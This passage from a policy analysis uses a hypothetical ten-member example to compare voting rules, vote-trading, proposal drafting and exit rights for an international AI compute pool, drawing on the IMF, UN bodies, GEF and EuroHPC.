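| One vote per state | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4 |
| More than 50% of contributions | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 70% of contributions | 3 | 3 | 1, 3 | None |
| Vetoes for A and B | None | None | None | None |
| 60% of states and of contributions | 3, 4 | 3 | 1, 3 | 4 |
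| Reversed vote, experts in favour | All | All | All | All |

With 51 percent, A decides every question that needs more than half of the contributions. It also gains a veto under the double majority, where the open model now has nine states but only 49 percent of contributions behind it. Any share above 40 percent would give A this veto. If the others' contributions stayed the same, A could pass 40 percent by contributing about a quarter more.

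Hiring the small states changes more results. With one vote per state, A can use their six votes to get its cyber-defence model approved and the open model refused, and B can use them to stop the chip-design model. But when a project needs the backing of states that make more than half of the contributions, B gains nothing from hiring the bloc, because A, C and D still contribute 55 percent.

The small states also get more for their votes if they bargain together. With one vote per state, A needs only three of the six to approve its cyber-defence model, so if they bargained separately, they would compete for those three places and A could offer them less. A would probably approach the governments that asked for the least, regardless of how much they contributed. At the 70 percent threshold, A would need small states with at least 15 percent of the contributions, so it would have to win over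 E, F and G or a larger group.

Money is less useful under the vetoes and the reversed vote. A can't overcome B's veto by paying small states, though it could offer B something to abstain. Under the reversed vote, the small states' votes alone can't stop a recommended project, so a buyer who wanted to stop one would do better to influence the experts before they made their recommendation.

### If undecided hours are shared out

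When A and B have vetoes and all four projects fail to win approval, the result depends on what happens to the unallocated hours. Suppose the pool has 1,000 hours and each project needs 400. If unallocated hours stay idle, no project runs. If members receive them in proportion to their contributions and can use them freely, the backers of the cyber-defence, chip-design and open models each have enough hours to run their project, but the translation model's backers have only 250.

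If every member instead receives 100 hours, the translation model's backers have 600 and the cyber-defence model's backers have only 300. The three projects that could run are then the ones that pass with one vote per state. If hours are shared by contribution, the three that could run are the ones that pass when votes follow contributions and the threshold is 50 percent. Members who disagreed about how to weight votes would probably disagree about the formula in the same way.

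EuroHPC has used a different default, which favours a project that already has computing time. *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) gave 5 percent of EuroHPC's time on each of five supercomputers to Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed digital copy of the planet. That was half of the time available for projects of strategic importance to the EU. Destination Earth could also use the other half until the governing board accepted another strategic project. EuroHPC could reduce the allocation if the project failed to use its assigned time.

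This default avoids waste, but it gives the existing project's backers a reason to delay competitors. In the ten-member example, if the small states' translation model were already using all the spare hours, those states would lose computing time whenever another project won approval. They might then oppose the chip-design and open models, which they would otherwise support. Destination Earth has kept its place so far, and EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, a list of board decisions, includes an October 2026 approval for 2027 and 2028.

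### Where the example misleads

The example treats each project separately, but real members would trade votes. If A, C and D support the translation model in return for the small states' votes on the cyber-defence model, every member except B supports both projects. Those nine states provide 80 percent of the contributions, which is enough to pass both projects under every voting rule in the table except the one with vetoes. At the 70 percent threshold, both projects would fail without the trade.

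The table also doesn't account for the limit on hours. If each project needs 400 of 1,000 hours, only two can run, but three win approval with one vote per state. Whoever sets the order of the votes could decide which approved project is left without enough hours. The reversed vote approves all four, so the body would still need a way to choose which two to run.

A is also much weaker than the United States would be. At the 70 percent threshold, A's 35 percent share lets it block projects but not approve them alone. The United States had about 75 percent of AI supercomputing power in 2025, and a member contributing that share could do both.

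A rule that passes more of these projects isn't necessarily more permissive, because another set of four could reverse the order. For example, a project that only A and B wanted would have members with 55 percent of the contributions behind it, but only two votes. Yes and no votes also don't show that some members care far more than others about the result. B might accept the chip-design model after a complaint but leave the body over the cyber-defence model.

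### How often members actually vote

The example assumes that members vote on every project. At the IMF, the chair usually judges the weighted "sense of the meeting" instead of calling a vote, a practice that dates from 1946, according to the IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings*. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office notes that the written summary also records minority views.

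The Global Environment Facility uses "consensus" in a stricter sense, which GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)* defines as a decision to which no member objects. If a chair counted support by contribution, as at the IMF, the cyber-defence model could pass with 55 percent. Under the GEF definition, none of the four projects would pass at first, because each has at least one opponent. B might still drop its objection to the chip-design model, since it would lose a double-majority vote. The six small states would have less reason to drop theirs to the cyber-defence model, because they could win such a vote.

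The UN General Assembly votes much more often, even on minor matters. On 10 March 2026 it adopted a resolution on International Coffee Day by 150 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026). The same list shows that the Assembly approved the UN's Working Capital Fund for 2026 without a vote. A state has little reason to care if it loses a vote on coffee, but members may try harder to agree about money because the UN needs the large contributors to pay.

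A habit of consensus can also end abruptly. In 2025 the sponsors of the Assembly's main yearly resolution on humanitarian aid withdrew it, after the Assembly had adopted it by consensus for three decades (United Nations, *Omnibus Humanitarian Text Withdrawn after Decades of General Assembly Consensus*). In December the Assembly adopted 20 resolutions from one of its committees by recorded vote before procedural objections stopped the rest (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*).

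A single member may also be able to insist on a vote. Under the *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund*, the chair of the Board of Governors must hold a formal vote if any governor asks for one. In a compute body, a small state could use such a right to make others take a public position on a great power's project, even if the small state expected to lose.

The Security Council votes on every resolution, but diplomats usually negotiate the text first. Security Council Report's *Annual Report 2025* found that 61 percent of the resolutions that passed that year did so unanimously, a figure that excludes drafts that failed. According to Security Council Report (2026), permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, and cast four vetoes in 2025.

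EuroHPC's board also formally approves lists of winning applications for computing time. Its published decisions include approvals for one round in July 2026 and another in November. For an international grant competition in 2025, independent experts ranked the proposals, the executive director reported the result, and the board approved the ranking, according to EuroHPC JU. As with the General Assembly's list of AI experts, a state that disliked one project might have to oppose the whole list.

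### Who writes the proposals

On the Security Council, a member called the penholder drafts each resolution and leads the negotiations on it. Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) lists the drafters of the Council's 44 resolutions in 2025. The United States, Britain and France wrote or helped write 37 of them. Russia helped write two and China one. All five countries have the same vote and the same veto, so the voting rule can't explain this difference.

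The three main penholders say they draft most resolutions because they have the staff and institutional memory. Drafting also lets them choose who sees the text first and set the pace of negotiations. They have often shown drafts to China and Russia before showing them to the ten elected members, although they now consult elected members more often. Renewing a peacekeeping mandate typically takes two to three weeks from the first full draft to the vote. Security Council Report notes that penholders may see a longer negotiation as a disadvantage because it gives others time to raise difficult issues.

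If A wrote the proposals in the ten-member body, it could combine its cyber-defence model with the small states' translation model and circulate the package just before a deadline, leaving B little time to offer the small states something better. If B wrote them, it might never combine the two projects.

Members have more control over drafting in the General Assembly. Any state can join the negotiations on a resolution, and the Assembly often appoints two states from different regions to lead major negotiations. A compute body could similarly pair a chip owner with a state that has few chips. That would be slower, and the pair might still depend on the chip owner for technical information.

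IMF board meetings are based mainly on staff papers, according to the IMF's published minutes. Directors circulate written statements and technical questions beforehand, and the staff reply. This lets directors challenge a proposal, but they are still responding to the staff's version of it.

The applicants for Destination Earth asked EuroHPC for computing time in October 2024. The executive director checked whether the request was relevant and sent it to the Commission, which had to decide whether the project was strategic. The director assessed the technical details only after the Commission agreed, then sent the result to the board, which approved the allocation on 27 November. If the Commission had refused, the process could have ended without any state voting on the project.

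### Who can leave, and who keeps the machines

Losing a vote matters less to a member that can leave and take the disputed resource with it. The right to leave and control of the resource often belong to different parties:

| Body | How often members vote | Who prepares proposals | Can the losers leave? | Who holds the resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Often, but seldom on the budget | Any member, or UN staff for the budget | The Charter has no exit clause, but states can stop paying | Members, until they pay |
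| IMF | Very seldom | Staff | Yes | The IMF |
| UN Security Council | On every resolution | Mostly the United States, Britain and France | A country can't escape sanctions by leaving | States that supply troops or enforce sanctions |
| Atomic Energy Agency | By consensus in the 2007 Iran case | Applicants and staff | Yes | Mostly the states that supply nuclear material |
| Seabed Authority | After trying for consensus | Applicants and the expert commission | Yes, and the United States never joined | No state owns the seabed, but companies own the mining equipment |
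| Environment Facility | Apparently never by double majority | Countries, partner agencies and the secretariat | Yes, and donors can also pay less next time | The World Bank, as trustee |
| Intelsat before 1973 | Most decisions were unanimous | COMSAT, the American manager | Yes | Intelsat owned the satellites, but the United States controlled launches |
| EuroHPC | After trying for consensus | Applicants, experts and the executive director | Yes, after six months' notice | Host sites in member states |

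The Environment Facility separates voting power from possession of the money more clearly than most bodies do. It replaced the World Bank's weighted voting in 1994, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025), but the Bank remained the trustee of its main fund, as GEF's *Rules of Procedure for the Global Environment Facility Council* (2024) state. A donor that loses a vote no longer holds the money it has already paid in, whereas a chip owner that loses one still has the chips in its own data centres.

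Intelsat was founded to own the satellite system itself, as Forethought notes. Once a satellite was in orbit, no member could easily retrieve it. A compute body could own its chips in the same way, but it would have to put them in some country, and that country's government could seize them or cut off their electricity.

Control of territory can outweigh a vote even in the Security Council. Britain explored options for a UN presence in Somalia after the current mission's planned end in October 2026, but dropped the idea largely because Somalia was uncomfortable with it. Somalia was then an elected member of the Council, with one vote and no veto, but it mattered more that the mission would have been on Somali soil. A state that hosted the pool's machines could similarly obstruct a project it had failed to vote down.

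EuroHPC has some protection against this. Under its statutes, any member can leave six months after giving notice but must still meet obligations that EuroHPC approved or took on before the notice. For the planned AI gigafactories, EuroHPC can own, for at least five years, the part of the computing equipment that the EU pays for. The operator also needs approval from a public governance body before moving critical equipment out of the EU. The Council of the European Union requires each hosting contract to give the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes. A worldwide body could write similar contracts, but no comparable court would have authority over both the United States and China.

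Suppose A loses the vote on the open model, leaves the body and takes its 350 hours. The other nine members have 650 hours left, and B's share rises from 20 to about 31 percent. Projects need 70 percent to pass, so B can now block them alone. The chip-design model, which passed easily while A was a member, now fails with 69 percent, even though everyone but B supports it. C to J therefore have a reason to make concessions to A even on votes they could win, because if A leaves, they lose both its computing time and the votes they need to overrule B.
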